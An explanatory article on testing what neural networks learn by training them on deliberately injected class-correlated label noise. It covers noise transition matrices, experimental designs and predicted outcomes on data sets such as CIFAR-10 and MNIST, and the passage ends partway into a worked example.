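# Testing what neural networks learn by training them on class-correlated label noise

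## What the test asks and the ideas it rests on

Label noise is the presence of wrong labels in a machine learning system's training examples. Most large data sets contain some by accident, but researchers also add it on purpose, in a pattern they choose, to find out what a neural network learns from its labels. CIFAR-10, for example, is a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, including cats, dogs and trucks, with 5,000 training images in each class. An experimenter picks 30% of the cats at random, changes their label to "dog" and leaves all other labels unchanged. The 1,500 wrong labels make up 3% of the training set. The experimenter then trains an image classifier on the whole set and tests it on 10,000 new photographs with correct labels.

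A network trained on such a set could learn only what cats look like, or it could also learn that cats are sometimes labeled as dogs, which is just as much a fact about the data. The test should show whether the network has learned the error pattern (the regularity in the wrong labels) as well as the intended features (the properties of an image that make it a cat).

### How a classifier trains and how to score it

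A neural network that classifies images is a long calculation with a great many adjustable numbers, its parameters. An image goes in, and a probability for each of the ten labels comes out. Song, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks*, describe the usual way to set the parameters. The training program draws a small batch of labelled images and computes a loss, a number that grows as the network's probabilities for the given labels shrink. It then shifts every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

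$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \frac{\eta}{b} \sum_{i=1}^{b} g_i$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the parameters, $b$ the number of images in the batch and $\eta$ the step size. The gradient $g_i$ is the direction in which the loss on image $i$ rises fastest. That loss depends on the network's probabilities and the training set's label $\tilde{y}_i$. The formula does not distinguish wrong labels from correct ones, so an image of a cat labeled "dog" moves the parameters toward predicting "dog" for that image, just as an image of a real dog would.

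An epoch is one pass through the training set. With batches of 128 images, an epoch over CIFAR-10 takes 391 updates. During the first epoch, every image is new to the network. Over a hundred epochs, the network trains on each mislabelled cat a hundred times, always with the same wrong label. Researchers call it interpolation when they train a network until it reproduces every training label, including the wrong ones.

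Training accuracy is the share of training images on which the network's answer matches the label in the training set. In the example, a network that gives every image its true label scores only 97%, and it must reproduce all 1,500 wrong labels to reach 100%. Clean test accuracy is the share of new images on which the network gives the true label. Noisy test accuracy is the share of new images on which its answer matches the label after the experimenter has corrupted the test labels by the same process, so that 30% of the test cats are labeled as dogs.

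A network that has learned the error pattern does badly on the noisy test if its answers occur in the same proportions as the noisy labels. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2019) worked out the score of such a network in *Understanding and Utilizing Deep Neural Networks Trained with Noisy Labels*. Suppose 70% of cats are labeled "cat" and 30% are labeled "dog". On a cat, the network's answer and the label are both "cat" with probability 0.7 × 0.7 and both "dog" with probability 0.3 × 0.3, so they agree 58% of the time. A network that always answers "cat" for cats gets 70%, and no network can be expected to do better, because chance alone decided which cats received the wrong label.

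Overall accuracy also hides where the errors fall. A network that calls 30% of cats dogs and makes no other mistake has a clean test accuracy of 97%, and so does a network that gets 3% of every class wrong. The test labels are not perfect either: *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets* estimates that at least 3.3% of the labels are wrong, on average, across ten widely used test sets, which is about the size of the whole effect. A confusion matrix avoids much of this trouble. It has a row for each true class and a column for each answer, and each cell holds a count. For the network that calls 30% of cats dogs, part of the matrix looks like this:

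| True class | Answer "cat" | Answer "dog" | Any other answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 700 | 300 | 0 |
| Dog | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Truck | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |

Each row of the confusion matrix shows how the network classified the test examples of one class. Of 1,000 test cats, it classified 300 as dogs, but it classified no dogs as cats. The noise has a table of the same shape, the transition matrix, whose entry $T_{ij}$ is the probability that an example of class $i$ carries the label $j$. Judging a result mostly means comparing these two tables. Networks confuse some cats with dogs even after training on true labels, so the cat row also has to be compared with the same row for a network trained on true labels.

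The experimenter also has to turn the network's probabilities into a single answer, and the method chosen can hide the pattern. Suppose the network gives every cat a probability of 0.7 for "cat" and 0.3 for "dog". Taking the top-scoring label gives "cat" every time, so the cat row is 1,000, 0, 0, even though the network has learned the error rate exactly. If the experimenter instead draws each label at random according to the probabilities, about 30% of the cats are labeled "dog".

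A majority-follower is a network that gives each kind of input its most frequent training label. A sampler is a network whose answers over a group of inputs occur in the same proportions as the group's training labels. If 30% of the training cats are labeled "dog", a sampler could answer at random, with a 30% chance of "dog" for each cat. It could also always give its most probable answer, if that answer is "dog" for about 30% of cats. In *Distributional Generalization*, Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) found roughly this second pattern in networks trained to interpolation.

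### Four kinds of label noise

Uniform noise, also called symmetric noise, makes every wrong label equally likely. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (Islam, Kristiadi and Milani, 2026) uses a definition in which a label stays correct with probability $1-\delta$ and each of the $K-1$ wrong labels has probability $\delta/(K-1)$. With ten classes and a noise rate $\delta$ of 30%, a cat is labeled "truck" 3.3% of the time and "dog" equally often.

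With class-correlated noise, the rate and direction of the errors depend on the true class, as they do for the cats labelled "dog". It is also called class-dependent, class-conditional or asymmetric noise. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) gives the example of annotators who call wolves huskies at a fairly constant rate, whatever the background or angle of the picture. A constant rate means that $P(\tilde{y} \mid x, y) = P(\tilde{y} \mid y)$, so once the true class $y$ is known, the image $x$ adds no information about the label. The 1,500 mislabelled cats look like the other 3,500, so even a network that has learned the pattern perfectly cannot work out which cats are mislabelled.

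Subgroup noise affects the labels of one recognisable part of a class, and that part has no label of its own. Nakkiran and Bansal relabelled every CIFAR-10 image as "animal" or "object", then changed 30% of the cats to "object". The network never received the label "cat", yet its errors on new images were concentrated on cats rather than rare everywhere or spread over all the animals. To produce this pattern, the network had to tell cats from other animals without labels that separated them, which makes subgroup noise a harder test than the cats-and-dogs example. In fairness research the subgroup is often a group of people, and *Fair-OBNC* (2024) describes such noise as group-dependent.

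With instance-dependent noise, the chance of a wrong label depends on the individual input, so the image carries information about the error. Islam and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a dog whose contrast they reduce step by step. The fur, snout and ears fade until little except the silhouette remains, and the picture starts to look like a black cat. It may then lose its dog label, which a photograph of a dog in good light would keep.

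*Label Noise Types and Their Effects on Deep Learning* (2020) shows how much the type of label noise changes a network's scores on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, when 35% of the labels are wrong. Under uniform noise, the network agreed with 58% of the noisy labels on held-out images and with 89% of the true labels on a clean test set. When the wrong labels fell on images that resembled another class, the figures were 83% and 76%. Only 65% of the noisy labels were true, so to reach 83% the network must have reproduced at least half of the wrong ones, on images it had not trained on. A developer who had only noisy labels would have preferred the second network, even though it was less accurate on the true labels.

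### Ignoring, memorising and learning the pattern

When a training image of a cat is wrongly labelled "dog", a network ignores the label if it still predicts "cat" for that image after training. It memorises the label if it predicts "dog" for that image but its predictions for other cats don't change. It learns the error pattern if the wrong labels change its predictions, or at least its probabilities, for cats that were not in the training set. A single network can do some of each, for example by ignoring the wrong labels early in training and memorising them later.

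Forouzesh, Sedghi and Thiran (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Track Memorization*, measure memorisation by a network's accuracy on the wrongly labelled part of its training set. They also tested how quickly two networks memorised a single picture, a deer labelled "cat". One network had trained on true labels and had a test accuracy of 95.36%, and the other had trained on data with 50% label noise and had a test accuracy of 58.35%. Both then trained on the deer alone. The weaker network learned the wrong label after 2 steps and the better one after 99, so how readily a network memorises depends on what it has already learned.

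A network can score highly on the wrongly labelled training cats by memorising them, so new cats are needed to test whether it has also learned the pattern. Even then, the results leave some doubt about the mechanism. A nearest-neighbour classifier only memorises the training set, giving each new image the label of the most similar stored image. Because 30% of the stored cats are labelled "dog", it will label about 30% of new cats as dogs too. If a network classifies 700 new cats as cats and 300 as dogs, that is good evidence that the errors have carried over to new inputs, but much weaker evidence that the network contains anything like a rule about cats and dogs.

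### From random labels to partly wrong ones

Interest in these distinctions grew after Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, replaced every label in a training set with a random one. A small version of the Inception network still reached 100% training accuracy on CIFAR-10, even though the labels had nothing to do with the images. Its test accuracy was 9.78%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. With the same settings and the true labels, the network also reached 100% training accuracy, and its test accuracy was 85.75%. On ImageNet, which has about a million images and 1,000 categories, a larger Inception network fit 95.20% of the random labels with training settings that had not been adjusted for them. Fitting began only after several passes through the training set, and then it went quickly.

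Traditionally, a perfect training score is a warning that a model may have overfitted, which means it has fitted accidental details of its examples and will do badly on new ones. Yet networks with perfect scores on true labels did well on new images. The networks could also fit random labels, so an inability to fit labels without a pattern does not explain this result. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) accepts that deep networks can generalise and concludes only that their architecture alone does not explain why. The usual techniques for keeping a network from fitting its data too closely do not explain it either. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that in most of the experiments, networks trained with these techniques still fitted random labels very well.

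Zhang and colleagues also corrupted only some of the labels, giving each image a uniformly random class with a fixed probability. The networks fitted the training set perfectly at every level of noise, and test error rose steadily toward that of guessing. Their explanation is that networks "capture the remaining signal in the data" and fit the noisy part "using brute-force". This may be a nearly complete explanation for uniform noise, since the wrong labels don't favor any class. It is less complete for the cats labelled "dog", because the pattern of errors is itself part of the signal.

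A year later, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) reported a seemingly opposite result in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*. They kept all the correct labels of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and added 100 random labels for each one. A network trained on the mixture still classified more than 90% of clean test digits correctly. In another experiment, with 20 noisy labels per correct one, they made some wrong labels more common than others, and accuracy held up as long as the correct label stayed the most frequent by a small margin. However, accuracy depends only on which label the network ranks highest. A network that picks the most frequent label would score well whether it ignored the error pattern or reproduced it in its probabilities, so the experiment doesn't show which happened.

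The answer matters to anyone who trains a model on human judgments, because people's mistakes are seldom uniform. CIFAR-100 sorts its images into 100 classes, grouped in 20 superclasses of five. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) collected human labels for the training images, and 40.20% of the labels for the 100 classes were wrong. According to *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026), 35% of the wrong labels name a class in the same superclass as the true one, such as one kind of tree for another. If the errors were spread evenly over the other 99 classes, about 4% would fall in the same superclass.

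The judgments used to train language models have similar faults. *RE-PO* lists annotator errors, inconsistent instructions and uneven expertise among the sources of noise in preference data, and Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) note that raters introduce systematic patterns as well as random errors. A model that does not learn such errors can end up more accurate than the people who labelled its data. If it does learn them, it will repeat them on new cases, and a check against fresh labels from the same people may well count the repeated errors as correct. The same problem can arise with labels from a weaker model.

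## Choosing which labels to make wrong

Before training starts, an experimenter who adds label noise chooses which classes receive wrong labels, which labels they receive, how often, and whether a wrong label replaces the correct one or appears alongside it in the training set. These choices affect much of what the test can show, because many common kinds of noise give a network nothing to learn except the classes themselves.

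### Writing the noise as a matrix

The transition matrix $T$ puts the classes, directions and rates into one table, with the true classes in the rows and the labels they receive in the columns. Each row adds up to 1, and the diagonal entry $T_{ii}$ is the share of class $i$ that keeps its true label. Take four classes in the order cat, dog, deer, truck. Uniform noise at a rate of 30%, and a pair flip that turns 30% of cats into dogs, look like this:

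$$
T_{\text{uniform}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.1 & 0.1 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 0.7 & 0.1 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 0.1 & 0.7 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 0.1 & 0.1 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix}
\qquad
T_{\text{pair}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.3 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}
$$

A pair flip gives all of a class's wrong labels to one other class. The usual version for CIFAR-10, given in *Stop Replacing Noise with Noise* (2026), labels birds as airplanes, deer as horses, trucks as automobiles, and cats and dogs as each other. *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction* (2026) also labels horses as deer, so two papers that both report "40% asymmetric noise" may have used different data.

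The percentage is also ambiguous, because it can refer to the corrupted classes or to the whole training set. If class $i$ makes up a share $w_i$ of the training set, the overall noise rate is $\sum_i w_i (1 - T_{ii})$. The usual CIFAR-10 pairs corrupt five of the ten classes, so a rate of 40% within those classes makes only 20% of all labels wrong. Publishing the whole matrix resolves both ambiguities, provided readers check whether the true classes are in the rows or the columns. *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) puts them in the columns.

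They also define the sparsity of a noise matrix, which is the fraction of its off-diagonal entries that are zero. Real noise tends to be sparse. A missile in ImageNet may well carry the label "projectile", but hardly ever "wool" or "wine". To generate noise of this shape, Kröber, Hoxha and Roscher (2026), in *An assessment of data-centric methods for label noise identification in remote sensing*, draw each class's noise rate from a normal distribution around a target, then use a random mask to decide which wrong labels can occur. A matrix of this kind, with an average rate of 30% and a sparsity of 0.5, could be:

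$$
T_{\text{sparse}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.75 & 0 & 0.25 & 0 \\ 0.10 & 0.65 & 0 & 0.25 \\ 0 & 0.28 & 0.72 & 0 \\ 0.20 & 0 & 0.12 & 0.68 \end{pmatrix}
$$

An arbitrary noise matrix makes the effect of the noise easier to identify. Training on true labels would not lead a network to classify 20% of trucks as cats, so if a network does this after training on data in which 20% of trucks are labeled as cats, the noise is the likely cause.

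### Which classes, in which direction and how often

The same reasoning applies to a single pair of classes. Flipping cats to dogs resembles a mistake that people make, but networks confuse some cats with dogs even without the noise. If the experimenter flips cats to trucks instead, almost all test cats classified as trucks will be due to the noise, so a much smaller effect can be detected.

Leaving some classes clean provides a comparison within the same training run, as long as noise in the other classes doesn't affect accuracy on the clean ones. Khanal and Kanan (2021), in *How Does Heterogeneous Label Noise Impact Generalization in Neural Nets?*, tested this on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They corrupted nine of the ten classes at eight noise rates from 0 to 100%, and repeated this with different clean classes. Accuracy on the clean class hardly changed at any noise rate, whether or not examples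 from other classes could be mislabeled as that class. Accuracy on the corrupted classes held until about 80% of their labels had been changed on MNIST, and about 60% on CIFAR-10.

Accuracy on the clean class counts only that class's own images, so it doesn't reflect cases where the network gives the clean class's label to other animals. Those errors appear in the clean class's column of the confusion matrix, not in its row. Label noise in the other classes can also reduce or remove the benefit that clean classes get from training alongside them. In another of Khanal and Kanan's experiments, a network learned two halves of CIFAR-100 as separate tasks and reached 79.50% on the first half, compared with 75.63% for a network trained on that half alone. The gain shrank as they corrupted more of the second half's labels, and it disappeared at full corruption. When the network overfitted the noise,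 its accuracy on the clean half could fall below that of the network trained only on that half.

Whether labels are flipped one way or both ways affects how often each label occurs. If 30% of the cats in CIFAR-10 are relabelled "dog", the dataset has 3,500 images labelled "cat" and 6,500 labelled "dog". A network that then answers "dog" whenever it is unsure about an animal may be responding to the frequency of the label rather than to anything about cats. If cats and dogs trade labels at the same rate, both labels keep their 5,000 images, but the dog images are no longer all labelled correctly. Noise from automatic labellers can be far more lopsided. When Islam and colleagues used networks to label degraded pictures, images from many CIFAR-10 classes tended to be labelled "frog" under heavy pixel noise and "cat" under blur.

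The noise rate has to be high enough to measure. With 1,000 test cats, a 1% flip should produce about ten errors, which are hard to distinguish from the network's ordinary mistakes. The rate also has to stay below the point where a wrong label becomes more frequent than the true one. Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*, put this point at 50% for a pair flip and 90% for uniform noise over ten classes. If the rate is 100%, so that every black cat is labeled "dog", the training set is consistent with a definition of "dog" that includes black cats, and there is no evidence in the data that those labels are mistakes.

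### Replacing correct labels or adding noise beside them

In all these designs, the wrong label replaces the correct one. Rolnick and colleagues instead kept the $n$ correct examples and added $\alpha n$ noisy ones. In their main experiments, the noisy examples were copies of the same images with randomly drawn labels. With $\alpha = 10$, a large network still reached 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet with $\alpha = 5$, the true label was among the top five predictions 70% of the time.

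At $\alpha = 20$, there are 20 noisy labels for every clean one, and some of the noisy labels are correct because they cover all ten classes, including the true one. Under uniform noise, each class receives two of the 20 on average. With the clean label, the true class has 3 of the 21 labels, or about 14%, while each wrong class has 2, or about 10%. The true label is therefore still the most frequent, even though wrong labels outnumber correct ones by 18 to 3. If all 20 noisy labels were wrong, this would be impossible, because the true class would have only one label and at least one of the nine wrong classes would have more than two.

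Those proportions are for uniform noise, which Rolnick and colleagues denote by $\delta = 0$. As the parameter $\delta$ rises, the noise leans more heavily on certain classes, until at $\delta = 1$ the most common wrong label is as frequent as the true one. The frequencies of the remaining labels fall away along a straight line. The order of the wrong labels matters too, so they tried three:

- a confusing order, in which the most frequent wrong label was the digit most easily mistaken for the true one
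- the reverse of that order
- a random order

To find out which digits were easily mistaken, they repeatedly trained a network on a small part of MNIST and recorded its errors on a test set.

In all three orders, a four-layer convolutional network trained on MNIST at $\alpha = 20$ was about as accurate as under uniform noise until $\delta$ was nearly 1. The random order lowered accuracy slightly more than the confusing one, which is somewhat reassuring for real data sets, where mislabeled examples tend to have the label of a similar class.

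Dilution is gentler than replacement, mainly because it leaves more correct labels in place. With $\alpha = 20$, diluting the 60,000 training images of MNIST gives 1.26 million examples, about 180,000 of them with the true label. Replacing labels in the same proportions would leave about 8,600 correct ones. The amount of correct data was critical. The network needed about 2,000 clean labels to reach 90% accuracy at $\alpha = 10$, and about 10,000 at $\alpha = 50$.

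Within a batch, the gradients from uniformly random labels point in many directions and roughly cancel, while those from the small surplus of correct labels add up. Larger batches should therefore help, and they did between 32 and 256 images per batch. When Rolnick and colleagues simulated an infinitely large batch by replacing the random labels with their average effect on the loss, accuracy did not fall as $\alpha$ grew. Class-correlated noise does not cancel like this. If 30% of cats carry the label "dog", the average gradient pulls the network's output on cats toward 70% "cat" and 30% "dog", however large the batch.

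Dilution is gentler than replacement, but it suits this test less well when it repeats the same image with several different labels, because no network can reproduce them all. The network therefore can't interpolate the training data by memorising wrong labels one by one, as it could with replacement. An experimenter could avoid these contradictions by diluting with new images instead. Rolnick and colleagues compared the two kinds of dilution on a subset of MNIST with 2,500 clean labels and found essentially the same accuracy.

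The added images lower accuracy most when they resemble the originals. When the noisy examples for CIFAR-10 came from CIFAR-100, accuracy dropped half as much, and when they were pure static, it did not drop noticeably.

### What class-correlated noise leaves untested

Whether the experimenter replaces labels or adds them, noise that depends only on a named class has a basic limit. The probability that an image $x$ carries the label $j$ is

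$$P(\tilde{y} = j \mid x) = \sum_i P(y = i \mid x)\, T_{ij}$$

This formula depends on the image only through $P(y = i \mid x)$, the probabilities of the true classes. Once a network recognises a cat, it only has to assign the fixed probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 to the labels "cat" and "dog". The intended features are therefore enough to fit the noise on new images as well as any network can. If a network repeats the cat-to-dog errors, its outputs have followed the label frequencies, but this is no evidence that it has learned anything about the images beyond what makes them cats.

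Chen, Ye and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Class-Conditional Assumption*, turned this limit into a check. Under class-only noise, a network can do no better than give each class its most frequent label, so its expected error on new noisy labels cannot be lower than

$$1 - \sum_i w_i \max_j T_{ij}$$

They applied the bound to Clothing1M, a million pictures of clothes from shopping websites, many of them mislabeled. Using a published estimate of the noise matrix, they got a bound of about 38%. But when they trained a network on half the images, its predictions differed from the noisy labels on only 16% of the other half. They calculate that class-only noise would produce such a gap with probability less than $10^{-21250}$. This calculation accounts for chance in the held-out half but not for errors in the estimated matrix, so it overstates the certainty. Still, the matrix would have to be very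 wrong to explain a gap of 22 percentage points, so the network must have predicted many of the wrong labels from details of the pictures.

To test whether a network can do that, an experimenter has to make the errors depend on something finer than the labels: a subgroup that has no label of its own, a property of the individual input, or a cue added deliberately.

### A ladder of designs

The designs below are ordered from those that require the network to learn the least to those that depend on features unrelated to the true class.

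| Design | What decides whether a label is wrong | What a network must detect to repeat the errors on new inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | Chance | The class; the errors have no preferred direction |
| Pair flip or sparse matrix | The true class and chance | The class |
| Subgroup noise | Membership in an unnamed part of the class, and chance | That part of the class |
| Instance-dependent noise | Details of the individual input | Those details, such as a resemblance to another class |
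| Planted cue | A mark added by the experimenter | The mark, which is unrelated to the class |

Uniform noise is useful for telling networks that ignore wrong labels from networks that memorise them. A pair flip mislabels examples of one class as a particular other class, so the experimenter can see whether the same errors appear on new inputs. Subgroup noise is the simplest design that can show that a network has learned a distinction missing from the labels. Nakkiran and Bansal, for example, used it with cats that were labelled only as "animals".

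For subgroup noise, each group $g$ needs its own noise rate $\eta_g$. Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, write it as

$$P(\tilde{y} = j \mid y = i, g) = \begin{cases} 1 - \eta_g & j = i \\ \eta_g/(K-1) & j \neq i \end{cases}$$

where $K$ is the number of classes. They set $\eta_g$ to zero outside the minority groups of two data sets. One was Waterbirds, which combines pictures of birds with backgrounds of land or water, and the minorities are waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. An existing method that corrects labels by consulting similar images did badly. As the noise in these groups rose from 10% to 60%, its accuracy on the worst group fell from 88.1% to 7.5%. At 60% most labels in the group are wrong, so similar images tend to confirm the error.

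Waterbirds is a flawed test of learned errors, however, because the noise pushes the network toward a mistake it already tends to make. Most landbirds in the training set appear on land, so a network that relies on the background tends to classify a waterbird on land as a landbird. Even without added noise, ordinary training reached only 62.6% accuracy on the worst group. A better subgroup would be one that a network trained on true labels classifies well.

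The network must also be able to recognise the subgroup from the image. *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction* approximates instance-dependent noise by dividing the data into 50 groups, each with its own random transition matrix. If the images are also assigned to groups at random, the network cannot tell which group an image belongs to, so it can learn only the average of the 50 matrices. The design would then be no better for this test than a single class-level matrix.

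Methods for generating instance-dependent noise usually use a trained network to identify hard images. Chen, Ye and colleagues train a network on the original labels and average its outputs over all epochs. For each image, they find the wrong class with the highest average probability. They then relabel the images where that probability is greatest, until they reach the desired noise rate. The image therefore determines both whether its label is wrong and which wrong label it gets. However, some groups of similar hard images may have no correct labels, so their errors could again look like part of a class's definition.

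*Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) uses a recipe with more chance in it:

1. Train a network on the clean test set.
2. Draw an error probability $q_i$ for each training image from a normal distribution around the target rate, with a standard deviation of 0.1.
3. Remove the true class from the network's output and rescale the rest to add up to 1.
4. Keep the true label with probability $1 - q_i$, and otherwise draw a wrong one from the rescaled output.

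Although this counts as instance-dependent noise, $q_i$ does not depend on the image. The image helps predict which wrong label it would get, but not whether it gets one. In experiments on artificial data, Oyen and colleagues found that noise with this property did no more damage than class-correlated noise. The recipe also builds the noise from the test images, which is awkward if the experimenter later measures the result on them. Experimenters can run the same kind of test on text classifiers. *Weed Out, Then Harvest* (2025) generates uniform, pairwise and instance-dependent noise for text.

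Islam and colleagues control the cause of the error more directly. They show four trained networks a degraded copy of each CIFAR-10 image, such as one with frost or blur, and take the label from one of the four at random. The experimenter can pair this label with the degraded copy, where the cause of the error is visible, or with the original image, where part of the cause is hidden. An optional filter keeps only images that all four networks classified correctly before they were degraded. With mild frost, the filter cut the noise rate from 10.1% to 2.8%, so most of the errors had come from images that at least one network already got wrong.

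They also propose a measure of how much the noise varies within a class:

$$\text{nth} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k} \sum_{i \in I_k} \lVert \bar{p}_i - \bar{p}_{(k)} \rVert^2$$

Here $N$ is the number of images, $I_k$ is the set of images in class $k$, $\bar{p}_i$ is the label distribution for image $i$, and $\bar{p}_{(k)}$ is the average distribution for its class. Class-only noise scores zero. A positive score is necessary but not sufficient for the upper rungs of the ladder. Random groups with different matrices would also score above zero, even though no network could predict their errors on new images.

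With planted cues, researchers don't have to decide what counts as a hard image. Thulasidasan, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2019), in *Combating Label Noise in Deep Learning Using Abstention*, put a smudge on 10% of the training images in STL-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, and gave the smudged images random labels. An ordinary network trained on clean data had a test accuracy of over 82%. When trained on the smudged set, it scored under 75% on a test set in which 10% of the images were also smudged. A network that kept its accuracy on the unmarked images and guessed on the smudged ones would score about 0.9 × 82% + 0.1 × 10% ≈ 75%, so guessing on the smudged images may explain the whole drop.

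A second network could decline to classify an image but was penalised for doing so. At its best epoch it declined on nearly all the smudged test images and few others, so it had learned that the smudge went with unreliable labels. When the experimenters instead randomised the labels of all the monkey images, it declined on about 80% of new monkey images. Random labels can show only that a network has learned to detect the cue. To test whether it repeats a particular error, the experimenter would have to give most smudged images the same wrong label.

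### The same noise rate with different effects

Comparisons of these designs show how little the noise rate alone reveals. *Label Noise Types and Their Effects on Deep Learning* tested four types on Fashion-MNIST. For class-correlated noise, it took the transition matrix from a trained network's own confusions. For clustered noise, it changed the labels of whole groups of similar images. For instance-dependent noise, a second network learned from softened outputs of the first, which bring out resemblances between classes, and images that looked uncertain received the label of the class they resembled. Clean test accuracy was as follows:

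| Share of wrong labels | Uniform | Class-correlated | Clustered | Instance-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 91% | 91% | 90% | 89% |
| 35% | 89% | 89% | 83% | 76% |
| 55% | 87% | 80% | 68% | 57% |
| 75% | 81% | 21% | 35% | 43% |

At moderate rates, class-correlated noise did no more harm than uniform noise, while noise that depended on the images did much more. At 75%, class-correlated noise was the worst. The network's predictions at that rate matched 36% of the noisy labels on held-out images, but only 25% of those labels were correct, so it must have reproduced some of the wrong ones. The ranking also depends on the data. On CIFAR-100 with 35% noise, accuracy was 31% with clustered noise, 38% with instance-dependent noise and 52% with the other two types.

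*The Resistance to Label Noise in K-NN and DNN* (2018) gives a simpler example of clustering. With 20% of MNIST labels wrong at random, a network could still reach 100% accuracy. When the same share of wrong labels was concentrated in groups of similar digits, with the same wrong label used throughout each group, accuracy dropped to 80%. The 20-point drop equals the share of wrong labels, as expected if the network gave each group's wrong label to new digits of the same kind.

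Concentrating the errors on fewer wrong labels has a similar effect, even when the errors depend only on the class. Kröber and colleagues explain this by how frequent the true label is compared with the most common wrong label. With ten classes and 40% noise, the true label is 13.5 times as frequent as any one wrong label if the noise is uniform, but only 1.5 times as frequent if all the errors in a class get the same wrong label (a pair flip). Oyen and colleagues tested several training methods meant to resist noise on CIFAR-10. With 40% wrong labels, one method reached 84% accuracy when each class had five possible wrong labels, 83% with two, and 57% with one.

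The choice of images to mislabel can matter just as much. In Oyen and colleagues' experiments on artificial data, accuracy fell most when they mislabelled points far from the boundaries between classes, with marked drops at noise rates of only 10% and 20%. Noise generators based on a network's confusion between classes mostly mislabel points near the boundaries, so they do not produce the worst case.

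More data helps against only some of these types of noise. *Label Noise Types and Their Effects on Deep Learning* found that on Fashion-MNIST with 35% noise, using the full training set instead of a tenth of it raised accuracy from 82% to 89% under uniform noise and from 76% to 89% under class-correlated noise. Under instance-dependent noise, accuracy went from 77% to 76% because the additional images added more examples of the same errors.

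## Predicting the possible results before training

In Nakkiran and Bansal's animal-and-object experiment, several different results could all produce a clean test accuracy of 97%, such as an error rate of 3% in all ten classes, 5% in each of the six animal classes, or 30% among cats alone.

Someone who sees only the accuracy after training can interpret it as any of these patterns. Experimenters can reduce this risk by calculating beforehand what each kind of network would score on each measure, and then choosing a noise rate and a measure for which the scores differ. For the cats labelled "dog", this takes simple arithmetic.

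### Deriving the majority-follower and the sampler

Suppose a network recognises the true class of every image. If a share $p$ of the cats carry the label "dog", an answer of "cat" matches a cat's noisy label with probability $1-p$, and an answer of "dog" matches it with probability $p$. For an image of class $i$, the answer that matches most often is

$$f(x) = \arg\max_j P(\tilde{y}=j \mid x) = \arg\max_j T_{ij}$$

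This is the majority-follower, which statisticians call the Bayes-optimal classifier for the noisy labels because no other rule has a lower expected error on them.

Training doesn't count errors directly, however. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the training label. If the network gives a cat the probability $q$ for "cat" and $1-q$ for "dog", its expected loss is

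$$-(1-p)\log q - p\log(1-q)$$

The derivative is zero when $q = 1-p$, so at $p = 30\%$ the best output for a cat is 0.7 for "cat" and 0.3 for "dog". The scoring rule determines whether this output makes the network a majority-follower or a sampler. The predictions below assume that the network is scored on its top label.

For a network to be a sampler under that rule, its top label must itself vary from cat to cat in the right proportions:

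$$P(f(x)=j \mid y=i) = T_{ij}$$

Chen and colleagues assume that the examples are independent draws from one distribution and that the network has enough capacity. They support the equation with experiments but do not derive it from the training process. The equation can arise, for example, with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of one stored image.

If the noise in the test labels is independent of the network's answers, the sampler agrees with the noisy labels of class $i$ at a rate of $\sum_j T_{ij}^2$. For uniform noise over $K$ classes, the sum is $(1-p)^2 + p^2/(K-1)$.

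The proportions can hold only for groups that the network can recognise. Nakkiran and Bansal include this condition in a conjecture about interpolating networks. Let $L(x)$ be a rule that sorts images into groups, and let $\varepsilon$ be the error rate of a network of the same type trained on the correct group names. Under the conjecture, the distributions of $(L(x), f(x))$ and $(L(x), \tilde{y})$ on new images differ by at most about $\varepsilon$. Nakkiran and Bansal prove the conjecture for nearest-neighbour classifiers under mild conditions.

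Mislabelled cats are 3% of the data. If the network gets 4% of images wrong when it learns the ten true classes, the conjecture's tolerance is larger than the whole effect, so a network that gave every cat the majority label would also satisfy the conjecture. The experimenter can get a sharper prediction by sorting the images only into cats and non-cats, which is an easier task, or by adding noise to more classes.

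### A step and a diagonal

On a graph of the share of new cats that the network classifies as "dog" against the noise rate $p$, the majority-follower's line stays at zero until $p$ reaches 50% and then jumps to 100%. The sampler's line is the diagonal, with 10% of new cats classified as "dog" at a noise rate of 10%. Nakkiran and Bansal plotted both lines for another pair of CIFAR-10 classes, and their interpolating network stayed close to the diagonal.

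A third possible line stays at zero at every noise rate. A network would produce it by giving the true label whatever the noise, perhaps because it learned about cats from other data. Below 50% noise, this network's results on new images look the same as those of a network that follows the majority label, so the experiment needs at least one noise rate above 50% to distinguish them.

The step and the diagonal differ by $p$ below 50% and by $1-p$ above it, so rates near 50% are the most informative. Very close to 50%, though, chance can decide which label has the majority. If each of 5,000 cats is relabeled "dog" with probability 49%, there is roughly an 8% chance that more than half of them will be. Rates of 40% and 60% avoid this problem. Using several rates also guards against coincidence, because a network that classifies 30% of cats as dogs for some unrelated reason will not follow the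 diagonal as $p$ changes.

### The running example in numbers

Suppose there are ten equally common classes, and the networks make no mistakes apart from those described. Cats are then a tenth of the test set, and 30% of the cats have the noisy label "dog".

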